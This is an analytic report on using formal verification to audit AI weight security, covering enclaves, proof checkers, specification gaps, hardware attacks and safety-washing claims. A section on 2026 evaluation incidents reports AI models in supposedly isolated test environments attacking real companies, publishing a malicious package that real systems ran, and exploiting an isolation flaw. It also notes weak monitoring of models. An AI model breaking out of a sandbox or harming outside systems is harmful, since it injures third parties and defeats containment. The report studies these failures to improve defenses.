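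Each side may distrust the other's computer, since the developer could rig its machine to display "valid" and the auditor's machine could secretly store the policies. They could buy a new computer together and leave it at the site, or use the enclave method of Schnabl and colleagues, replacing the test program with the proof checker and the model with the policies. The enclave would release only the answer and its signed statement.

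Checking a proof in an enclave should add much less overhead than testing a model in one. Most of the prototype's overhead came from running a model without a GPU, which proof checkers and solvers don't need. If the enclave slowed proof checking by the same factor of 2.2, a half-hour check like the Nitro proof's would take a little over an hour. Schnabl and colleagues didn't test this use, but it needs no new hardware. The auditor should choose another company's enclave for a proof about AWS's own systems.

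### The 2026 test environments that were not isolated

In 2026, a false claim about isolation led to break-ins at real companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

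In one incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In a third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

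Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers, had built all the environments involved. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and cited time pressure. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also reached real systems during Irregular's tests.

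These environments had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incidents don't show that anyone's weights were exposed. But the security of a weight enclave depends on the same claim, that nothing inside it can reach the internet. In these environments the claim was false for months, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed.

Sampling test runs would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them contained the three incidents. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The configuration error existed whether or not a model used it, so checking the configuration didn't depend on finding one of those runs.

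A reachability check like the one Tiros performs would have caught the error under three conditions:

- **Specification:** somebody had to specify that this environment must have no path to the internet.
- **Coverage:** the check had to include Irregular's real network, with every container and proxy.
- **Timing:** it had to run after the final setup and before the first test, with the power to stop the test.

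The specification may have been the real obstacle. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some tests need internet access to be realistic. The check would have passed if Irregular had written a specification that allowed access, but failed if Anthropic had run it against the statement in its own prompt. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers.

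Two other incidents from the same summer show where a reachability check stops being useful.

| Incident | How the model reached the internet | Would a reachability check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Claude | Through a path left open by mistake | Yes, with the right specification |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | The testers had deliberately given it access | No, because the path was intended |
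| OpenAI's test that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models | Its models exploited an unknown flaw in the isolation software | Probably not, because the flaw was in software that the check assumes works |

A much simpler test, trying to open a website from inside the environment, would probably have caught Irregular's error as well. But a failed attempt rules out only that route, so a proof is more valuable when the environment must allow one connection and block all others. Anthropic now asks its partners for something close to this. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and the partner should verify the configuration before every evaluation.

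Anthropic's review also started from an incomplete inventory. Its first search missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR has begun an independent investigation, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. An auditor checking isolation would need similar access to a partner's network, which a contract with the developer alone might not provide.

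### Proofs written by AI

With AI models, proofs about programs take much less work to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project's system automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail.

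While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 particular ways of calling them, in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Most data centers use x86 or Arm processors, so they run different files from the ones in the proofs. An auditor would have to ask for a proof about the file the data center runs, or for evidence that connects that file to the one in the proof.

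The method would be most useful for code that reads messages from outsiders, such as a gateway's request parser, because attackers often exploit memory errors there. But a program that never crashes can still send the weights to the wrong person, so the claim about who may receive them needs a separate specification, which no fuzz test contains.

These proofs are too long for anyone to read. Those in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take an auditor almost six years at one line per second without a break. OpenNET puts the average at about 600,000 lines per program, compared with about 330,000 for AWS's proof about the Nitro engine. The length doesn't matter much if the auditor can run the checker and read the specification.

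Theorem's *lf-lean*, a different project that translated material from one proof assistant to another, reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual work. People write one general rule that generates the specification for every task, so they don't have to review each translation. That suits translation, where every task has the same goal, but a developer's access rules, gateway and key service each need a different specification.

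Audits will therefore need skilled people for the specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a benchmark for AI-written verified programs and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Access rules are simpler than many programming tasks, so specifications for them may contain fewer errors, but this result should discourage an auditor from accepting a specification just because an expert wrote it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also argues, from commercial experience, that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus's employer sells help with those choices, but the errors in the benchmark support their view.

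Auditors can also reasonably ask for more now that proofs take less work. When a proof took years, a developer could say that verifying its gateway was impractical. That excuse is much weaker for a small program in 2026. The developer could have AI redo the proof after each change to the gateway's code, rather than freezing the code to keep the proof valid.

### Proposals for verified AI infrastructure

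*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent agenda. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields helped identify and rank areas of work. Four of the ten they considered most important are directly relevant to proofs about weights.

| Rank by importance | Proposal | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Confidential computing for weights, code and data | Evidence that the attested program is correct |
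| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | Agreed rules for specifications and assumptions |
| 8 | A tamper-resistant hardware module for weights | A small, stable object to verify |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Mechanisms that provably prevent certain actions, such as unauthorized copying of weights |

The hardware module is probably the best target for a proof. If it performed only a few operations on the weights and changed rarely, it would resemble the smart card chips that already reach the highest levels of Common Criteria. But the accelerators that run the model also need the weights. If the weights leave the module for ordinary accelerators, a thief can steal them there, and if the accelerators are inside the module, it is no longer small. One option is to verify only the parts that control what enters and leaves the module, and to rely on physical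 protection for the rest.

The SL5 task force's draft mentions a complementary approach, a restricted set of verified enclave operations. Fifty operations give 125,000 possible sequences of three, and testing every sequence soon becomes impractical as sequences get longer. A proof can avoid this by showing that each operation preserves one property, for example that anything derived from the weights keeps a "secret" label until the gateway releases it. Any sequence of those operations then preserves the property too. Deciding what the gateway may release is the difficult part, because a model's ordinary answers also derive from its weights.

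The ranking comes from a small group, and some of the people who wrote it up have commercial interests. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits, and that another co-founded a company whose products align closely with the recommendation on formal verification. RAND's independent reviewers checked the work for bias. The proposals are sensible, but they are for future work, and auditors don't yet have a finished weight module or an agreed audit protocol. Auditors can use proofs about access policies and network paths without either.

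## How can a correct proof support a false conclusion about security?

A security proof is about a model of real machines, programs and people. If the model leaves out something an attacker can use, the proof can be correct even though the conclusion drawn from it about the real system is false. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that no attack can refute a sound proof. They give the example of "row-hammer" attacks, which change a memory cell by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. A proof that assumes only a write to a cell can change it is still correct after such an attack, but it's poor evidence that the computer was secure.

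### A thief with a valid key

Tamarack, the invented developer from the previous section, proved that only the roles *train*, *serve* and *evaluate* can read the files in its 14 buckets. Suppose a thief steals the login key for *evaluate*. In the formula, *p* is the role AWS recognizes after checking the key, so the thief's requests have *p* = evaluate and meet the specification.

Tamarack can make the specification stricter by also requiring that requests come from the weight cluster's network, *w*:

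May(*p*, *b*, *e*) ⇒ *p* ∈ {train, serve, evaluate} ∧ network(*e*) = *w*

If the solver proves this version, the thief can't use the stolen key from their own computer. A thief who controls a machine inside the cluster can still use it, so the auditor needs evidence about how Tamarack stores its keys and monitors their use.

A specification can also omit something its authors do care about. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an example in IronFleet, a verified system that keeps identical copies of data on several servers. Clients resend a request if they get no answer, so the servers have to recognize duplicates. Otherwise, a request to add $100 to an account could add $200. IronFleet's code recognized duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers changed seven lines to switch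 the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include handling duplicates. They added a comment to the code saying so. Both definitions are defensible, but an auditor who had read only that IronFleet was "verified" would not have known which one the developers had used.

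The researchers' method is a good way to test a specification. Tamarack's auditor could add a fourth role to a copy of the policy, or remove the network condition, and run the solver again. If the altered policy still passes, the specification is too weak. Larger programs can take many attempts. A tool that made random changes to IronFleet's code needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to find a change that switched off the duplicate check and still passed verification.

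### Bugs at the edges of verified code

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code, tested the systems under network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
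| "Shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside a request |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The hidden command worked because Verdi used line breaks and spaces to separate commands but didn't distinguish them from line breaks and spaces in a client's data. A client could send a command whose text contained a line break and a second command, and the server would execute both. The verified code handled each command correctly, but it relied on the unverified code to pass on only commands that a client had actually issued.

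The same mistake could defeat a verified gateway for model weights. Suppose the proof establishes that the gateway releases a file only after two accounts approve the request. If the unverified code shows the approvers one file name but passes two to the gateway, the gateway releases the second file even though nobody approved it.

Another bug crashed Verdi's leading server when a different server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The leading server ran out of stack memory while trying to assemble the missing entries. The code came from a verified program and its logic was right, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it needed.

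None of the 16 bugs was in the distributed protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers agree on the data, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. They also examined 555 bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many users and went through a different kind of review. But finding no protocol bugs in eight months is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

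A mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it. If a specification would hide one in 20 coding mistakes, verification would leave about two of a program's original 40. Verification catches fewer mistakes when one person writes both the code and the specification, since a misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, an administrator who misreads StringEqualsIfExists might use it in both the policy and the bound it is checked against.

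The most useful finding for an auditor is probably that the bugs were concentrated in the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools. These typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. The researchers built a test kit that focuses on them, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the code that reads requests, writes files and reports the prover's result.

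### When the solver or its wrapper is wrong

IronFleet's build tool ran the prover on each file and read its output. If the prover crashed, the output contained a normal summary with no errors, followed by a crash message. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it counted the crash as a success and accepted any program, even one containing the claim that "false" was true. In a separate bug, interrupting the verifier on Linux or macOS produced a report that the files had passed.

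Neither bug was in the part of the software that reasons about proofs. Testing the tool with a false claim, as Tamarack's auditor might test the solver with a faulty policy, can reveal such problems, but one test isn't enough. A prover may crash only when a machine runs short of memory, so the tool could reject the false claim and later accept a real violation.

Solvers also have bugs in their reasoning, as in the earlier example where Z3 overlooked the solution −1. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) searched for more by replacing parts of existing formulas with new expressions and giving the resulting formulas to several solvers. If the solvers disagree, at least one is wrong. The method found 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, of which the developers have confirmed 43 and fixed 40.

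The most dangerous bug for an auditor makes the solver answer "unsatisfiable" when a violation exists. Not all 43 bugs do this. In one of the 43, cvc5 found a correct solution and then rejected it, but only when the formula contained a "there exists" clause almost unrelated to the rest. A solver can therefore give the right answer for thousands of policies and fail on one that differs in a seemingly irrelevant detail.

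A certificate like the one for the bucket policy protects the auditor from such errors, and it works for arithmetic too. Suppose two gateways may together send at most 5 megabits per second, and the question is whether each can send at least 3. The solver has to satisfy three conditions:

*a* + *b* ≤ 5, −*a* ≤ −3, −*b* ≤ −3

The solver returns "unsatisfiable" and a multiplier for each condition, all equal to 1 here. The checker multiplies each condition by its number, adds them up and gets 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so the three conditions can't all hold. The checker only has to do arithmetic, and the wrong multipliers would not have produced a contradiction.

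The extended version of Z3 in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* writes certificates with steps like this one. Where Z3 can't yet justify a step, it leaves a "hole", and a hole always fails the check. This is the right way to fail, because the auditor may reject a valid proof but won't accept an invalid one. However, the checker reads only the kind of formulas that the Rust verifier Verus produces, so somebody would probably have to extend it before auditors could use it on access policies.

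In the tests reported in *Lean-SMT* (2025), an independent checker, Ethos, verified 98% of the proofs from the solver cvc5. An auditor should treat the other 2% like an "unknown" result, since a proof that fails the check may still have a true conclusion.

The auditor now has to trust the checker. With Ethos, this includes trusting the formal list of reasoning rules that cvc5 may use, because an unsound rule would let the checker accept invalid proofs. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, another widely used checker. *PICID* (2025), a paper on proofs about neural networks, nevertheless rates it as more trustworthy than most neural network verifiers because it is mature, open source and comparatively small. Auditors can also translate proofs from Carcara's input format into Isabelle/HOL and check them again there. Running both checks would take modest extra effort for a claim on which the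 safety of a frontier model's weights depends.

### Hardware that departs from the model

Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the hardware problem with two lines of code. The program reads item *i* of a list only if *i* is smaller than the list's length. From the code alone, one could prove that the program never reads past the end of the list. Until early 2018, most engineers would have concluded that a real processor running it wouldn't either.

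Many processors, though, predict the outcome of the comparison and start reading before they have finished it. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already left a trace in its cache. In the Spectre attack, an attacker measures that trace and can learn about memory that the program was never supposed to read. Some engineers have added this kind of prediction to their models, but nobody can rule out that later research will reveal another processor feature that the models lack.

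In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers published attacks on confidential computing hardware, which is meant to remove much of the need to trust the machine's owner. In some of the attacks, a person with physical access to a server placed a cheap device between the processor and its memory, and in at least one case this recovered keys that the hardware uses for remote attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign a statement that a machine is running the verified gateway when it is running something else. The proof about the gateway is still correct and the fingerprint still matches, but the weights are on a different machine.

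These results don't show that anyone's proof was wrong, since the makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. But they mean that an auditor who relies on remote attestation also needs to know who can open the server. At RAND's higher security levels, where the attacker is a state, security has to rest on guards and visitor logs as well as proofs.

### Settings that change after the proof

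Assurance "inherently reflects a moment in time", as the National Academies put it. An automatic check after every policy edit shortens the gap, but for model weights a short gap can be long enough. On a data-center connection of 100 gigabits per second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

If Tamarack's solver needs a second to find a bad edit and an engineer needs five minutes to reverse it, a thief who is already waiting has time to take everything. The check should run before an edit takes effect and block any edit that fails. A limit on outbound data would also help by lengthening the theft from 160 seconds to months.

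A proof can stop applying to a system even when the verified code hasn't changed. In 2018, seL4's proof of confidentiality assumed that the kernel's mechanism for passing on device interrupts was switched off, so drivers had to check their devices repeatedly for events. If an engineer had switched the mechanism on, the theorem would no longer have applied. The kernel would probably still have kept different programs' memory separate, but nobody had proved this for a kernel with interrupts on, and Murray and van Oorschot couldn't tell how much work such a proof would take.

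An auditor can turn an assumption like this into an ordinary control. In this case, a program could read the interrupt setting every hour and report any change.

### Permitted requests that add up to a leak

A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory so that the cloud provider's hypervisor can't read it. In AMD's design, a small security module inside the virtual machine holds secret keys and manages memory for the customer's operating system. In *VeriSMo*, Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) wrote such a module in Rust and verified it, assuming that both the hypervisor and the operating system might be hostile.

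While verifying the part that changes the status of memory pages, they discovered that the two could work together to steal the module's key:

1. The operating system asks the module to share one of its pages with the hypervisor. The module agrees, since the page belongs to the operating system and contains no secrets.
2. The hypervisor, which controls where pages are located in physical memory, redirects that page to the place where the module keeps its key.
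3. The operating system asks the module to make the page private again. The module accepts the page and gives the operating system access to it, and the operating system reads the key.

Both requests are legitimate, and the hypervisor is allowed to move pages. The attack works even if the module takes the usual precautions of checking that the page belongs to the operating system and locking it against simultaneous changes. To prevent the attack, the module has to erase the page after accepting it and before handing it over.

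AMD's module didn't do this. Zhou and colleagues reported the problem in early May 2023, and AMD fixed it, but a successor project that reused AMD's code still had the bug early in its development.

The proof exposed the bug because the model allowed the hypervisor to interfere between any two steps. If the researchers had modeled a hypervisor that only did what the module asked, they could have proved the faulty version secure. The choice of attacker model also limits what a proof can show about the SL5 task force's "composition attacks" on weight enclaves. A proof about each permitted operation on its own would miss these attacks, and even a proof about all sequences of operations would catch only those that use the powers the model gives the attacker.

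VeriSMo also shows that much of a proof's value can come from the work of writing it. Shapiro, whom Murray and van Oorschot cite, thinks software becomes more robust mainly because writing a proof forces engineers to understand the problem rigorously. On this view, even an incomplete proof is worth having. An auditor could therefore ask which problems a company found and fixed while writing its proof. A company that can't name any may have started with excellent code, or it may have written a very weak specification.

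The history of seL4 also supports this view, though less clearly. When its developers finished the confidentiality proof in 2012, they wrote that it could miss a channel in a part of the processor that the kernel never reads and fails to clear. Within a month, a colleague found such a channel on the processor that the proof covered. Two programs that the kernel was supposed to isolate could have used it to signal to each other. The developers then used a detailed model of the processor to search for other channels. The proof had missed the leak, but the developers had described that kind of leak accurately enough for a reader to know where to look.

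### A verified calculation with unverified inputs

A proof can also be about the wrong thing. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a system for rating how feasible 54 attack techniques are against an AI project. A human assessor looks at the project's files and scores each security control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A program converts these scores into a feasibility rating for each technique, where 3 means most feasible.

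Their solver proved all 302 statements they gave it about this program. The proofs show that the program always produces a rating between 0 and 3, that the rating follows the declared rules, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. These are sensible properties, and a spreadsheet of handwritten rules could easily violate them.

But people assign the scores. When two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two projects, they agreed on 18 of the 30 scores. Eleven of the other 12 differed by one point. In the last, one assessor gave the vulnerability scanning in KServe, a tool for running AI models, a 0 and the other gave it a 2. If scanning were the only listed defense against some attack, the program would rate that attack 3 using one score and 1 using the other. Both calculations would be correct, and the proof would not show which rating to use.

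Even the verified properties are weaker than they seem. A program that rated every attack 3, whatever the evidence, would always produce a rating in the right range and would never penalize a stronger control. Huang and colleagues saw something close to this when they tried a stricter way of combining controls. Every attack on all five projects they studied got the highest rating, both before and after hypothetical improvements. They recommend testing for this problem.

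The researchers acknowledge the role of human judgment. For disputed scores, both assessors review the evidence again and keep the lower score if the evidence is still ambiguous. A reader who sees only "formally verified" next to an AI security rating could still think the rating itself has been proved. An auditor should check what the theorem is about, which here is a scoring program and not an AI system.

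### Reading the fine print

Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which a customer may discover only after a disaster. They distinguish three kinds of assumption, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

| Kind of assumption | Example | Evidence an auditor could use |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions the operator can control | Device interrupts are off | The actual settings, monitored for changes |
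| Limits on the attacker | The attacker can't measure time | A judgment about who might attack and what they can do |
| Facts about the surroundings that nobody in the project controls | The hardware behaves as its manual describes | Tests, manufacturers' notices, published attacks |

Engineers can make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker. An auditor who sees such an assumption should ask whether the real attacker has the same limits.

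Finding the assumptions takes expertise. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. Some assumptions are never stated and exist only as details of the model. For example, one model of an Arm processor had around 7,000 lines of definitions, and only a careful reader would have noticed that it misrepresented cases that Arm's manual leaves unpredictable. Murray and van Oorschot think this error probably didn't matter for the isolation properties proved with the model, but it would matter for other properties.

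They also ask what a proof is worth once one of its assumptions has failed. They know of no way to measure this, but they expect that some value remains. In Tamarack's case, how much remains depends heavily on which assumption fails. If the auditor finds a fifteenth bucket with weights, the proof about the other 14 is unaffected, but if AWS's translation of policies into formulas contains a mistake, all 14 results are suspect.

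### Would sampling have done better?

Most of these failures would also mislead an auditor who reads a random sample.

| Failure | Would a sample have caught it? |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen key | No, because the policies in the sample are correct |
| Unverified code mishandles requests | Only if the auditor also tests the running system |
| The solver gives a wrong answer | Possibly, if the policy is in the sample and the auditor reads it correctly |
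| The hardware leaks | No |
| Someone loosens a setting for an hour | Rarely |
| Permitted requests combine into a leak | Very unlikely, because each request looks fine |
| An assessor's score is wrong | Possibly, if the auditor looks at the original evidence |

Suppose a company has 2,000 access policies, four of which expose weights, and the auditor reads 25. The chance of missing all four is about 95%. Let *q* be the chance that something defeats both methods, such as an incomplete inventory, and *s* the chance that a weak specification or a solver bug hides the four policies from the proof alone. The chances of missing the problem are then

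proof: *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

sample: *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.95

If *q* is 10% and *s* is 5%, the proof misses the problem 14.5% of the time, and a sample of 25 policies out of 2,000 misses it 95.5% of the time. These figures are invented, but the proof misses the problem less often than the sample for any *s* below 95%, so the sample would be better only if the specification were very bad.

The formula leaves out one disadvantage of the proof, which is that a weak specification misses the same violation every time the solver runs, while each new audit draws a new sample. After ten annual audits, the chance that every sample has missed the four policies falls to about 60%. An auditor who reads policies may also notice a problem that nobody thought to specify, such as a role that belongs to a departed contractor. Reading a few policies by hand each year, and having a different person review the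 specification, would preserve most of this benefit with little extra work.

Tests of the running system have limits too. Feeding random inputs to a program gives assurance only if the program in use never reaches a state that the tests missed, which Murray and van Oorschot consider extremely unlikely for any substantial program. The National Academies add that deployed software often has defects in code that the developers tested, but not in a way that would have revealed them.

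A proof can make an audit worse if the auditor treats it as a reason to do less work overall. The auditor should use the time no longer spent reading policies to check the proof's assumptions.

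## What would stop proofs from being used for safety-washing?

A company can mislead people with a valid proof by proving something about one component and describing the result as if it covered the whole system. The easiest protection is for the company to publish the theorem and its assumptions next to the claim, and for someone else to choose what gets proved. These measures don't help if the auditor is careless or the company hides a copy of the weights, so slower remedies such as oversight and liability also matter.

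### From greenwashing to safety-washing

"Safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", a word the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 after seeing hotels ask guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment while doing little else for it. Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI in a 2022 essay, *Safetywashing*. A 2024 paper of the same title by Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could report progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model.

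Safety-washing happens whenever a measure seems to show more safety than it does, even if nobody lies or intends to mislead. Audit-washing is the same thing done with an audit. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a badly designed audit can excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce.

Proofs are prone to safety-washing partly because "proved" sounds final, whereas auditors hedge their opinions with phrases like "reasonable assurance". Few readers know that "proved" applies only to a theorem with assumptions, and most couldn't check the theorem anyway, since even a leading expert needed about a week to understand seL4's. The company that pays for the proof also chooses the theorem, and will tend to choose one that it can prove and that sounds impressive. Outsiders rarely hear about failed attempts.

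Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A published theorem is exact, so an expert can compare it with the press release and point out any differences, which makes safety-washing harder than if the public saw only the press release.

### Three descriptions of one proof

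AWS has described the scope of its Nitro Isolation Engine proof in at least three ways.

| Source | Words about the scope | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Mulligan's announcement to researchers, December 2025 | "behaves as specified for all operations" | Some results hold "providing our modelling assumptions are accurate" |
| Saidi's blog post, June 2026 | "covers the hypercalls for the core VM lifecycle" | The Rust compiler and the hardware have to be correct |
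| Wilson's conference slides, 2026 | "mathematical proof of isolation" | None in the text of the slides |

"All operations" and "the core VM lifecycle" don't seem to describe the same scope. Mulligan may have meant every operation in the model at that time, AWS may have added operations to the engine afterwards, or the announcement may have been loosely worded. One of Mulligan's examples was the handling of aborts, which AWS described in mid-2026 as only partly proved. The public statements don't explain the difference.

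Saidi's description is the more reliable one because it is later and narrower than Mulligan's, and a company has little reason to understate its own proof on launch day. It supports the conclusion that the proof covers the core operations under stated assumptions, but not that the proof covers everything an ordinary virtual machine does.

The slides alone support even less. Wilson describes the engine's white paper as covering the architecture that enforces isolation "across all AWS workloads", but AWS has released the engine only on machines with Graviton5 processors. A customer renting an Intel machine could easily think the proof applies to it. The slides also call the engine's proof comparable in rigor to seL4's. The method may be as rigorous, but so far outsiders can check only seL4's proof.

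Slides are short, and Wilson may have explained the limits aloud, so their text is no evidence of an attempt to mislead. But slides circulate without the speaker. AWS could avoid the problem with one sentence that it uses everywhere:

> We have proved that starting, running and removing a virtual machine on Graviton5 machines keeps its private data isolated, if the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

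Wilson's slides call claims without assurance "veneer security". By that standard, a claim of proof should come with enough detail for a reader to find out what supports it.

### "Mathematically provable compliance" on Amazon Bedrock

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of AWS's AI model service Amazon Bedrock, compare a chatbot's answer with a set of rules. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. An April 2026 post, reproduced in TraeAI's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, went further and offered "mathematically provable compliance".

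The process has four steps:

1. The customer's written rules become logical formulas.
2. A language model translates the chatbot's answer into values for the variables in those formulas.
3. A solver determines whether the values are consistent with the rules.
4. The customer gets the result, including any rules that the answer broke.

Only the third step is a proof. Suppose a bank requires extra approval for any trade over $1 million unless the client has a tier-1 rating. Write *v* for the value of the trade, *t* for "the client is rated tier 1" and *a* for "the trade has extra approval". The rule is

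*v* > 1,000,000 ∧ ¬*t* ⇒ *a*

A chatbot writes, "Harrow held a tier-1 rating until March, so its $1.4 million trade needs no extra approval." The correct translation has *t* = false and *a* = false, which breaks the rule. If the translating model leaves out "until March", it sets *t* = true, and the solver correctly finds that the rule holds. The bank then has a valid proof that assumes a rating Harrow no longer holds.

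When AWS made the feature generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". That figure makes sense as a measure of the translation rather than of the mathematical proof. At 99% accuracy, a company that checks 10,000 answers a day would get about 100 wrong results daily. Some would be false alarms, and others would be wrong answers with a proof attached.

Retries can make this worse. In the design that AWS recommends for compliance checks, a failed answer goes back to the model, which can try again up to three times. Suppose the model keeps producing answers that break a rule, and a mistranslation lets each one through with a probability of 2%. The chance that one of the four attempts passes is then

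1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

The design also drops checklist items that fall outside the rules and records why. An auditor should read those reasons, because the hardest item may have been dropped even if every remaining item passed.

One of AWS's examples involves First Education & Technology Group, which runs an AI learning system for students. The consultancy PwC translated the principles of a school safety framework into ten rules, and the checks compare each answer with those rules. A solver can prove at most that a translated answer meets the rules. Whether the rules capture the framework is a judgment that PwC made for a paying client.

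AWS was more careful in another post about the checks, where it wrote that automated reasoning gives "certainty (under given assumptions)". That qualifier makes the claim defensible. The product is probably better than asking a second language model whether the first one's answer looks right, because the solver applies the rules the same way every time. Engineers in Amazon's delivery business use it to review proposals for vehicle chargers, which now takes minutes instead of about eight hours. The engineers still make the decisions, and an engineer who looks at the extracted numbers can notice a translation error that the solver can't detect.

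An AI developer could run its weight-security procedures through such a tool and tell an auditor that compliance was "proved". The auditor should ask for the translated statements and compare a sample of them with the original documents. The audit would again rely on sampling, but to check the translation, where mistakes are most likely.

### Certificates that companies pay for

Companies that check payment-card security have certified insecure websites. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built an online shop with 35 vulnerabilities they could switch on and off, and had six commercial scanning services examine it. None fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and services issued certificates while the shop still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation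 that should have disqualified them from compliant status.

These results show that companies can keep selling certificates based on scans that miss obvious problems, but not that PCI DSS assessors are equally unreliable, since a full assessment is more expensive and more thorough than these scans. The merchant wants to pass, and the card companies and shoppers who bear the risk don't choose the scanner.

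The anonymous exposé *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) accused the compliance start-up Delve of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks. The accusations cover both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Inc. reported that several clients, including the software company Lovable, said they were moving to competitors.

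Delve disputes the allegations. It attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard templates and points out that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. Neither IANS nor Inc. confirmed the anonymous author's account, and clients may leave a company over bad publicity alone. The case therefore shows how such a fraud could work, but it isn't evidence that one took place.

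A machine-checkable proof would be harder to fake than a screenshot, because an invented proof fails when somebody checks it. But anyone can write a strict access policy that no real bucket uses and produce a genuine proof that the policy keeps outsiders out, so the auditor has to read the policies directly from the cloud account.

### What readers of a redacted report miss

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models, but withheld some material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

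They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards were good. A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion for a worse reason, and would have been slower to change it as the models improved.

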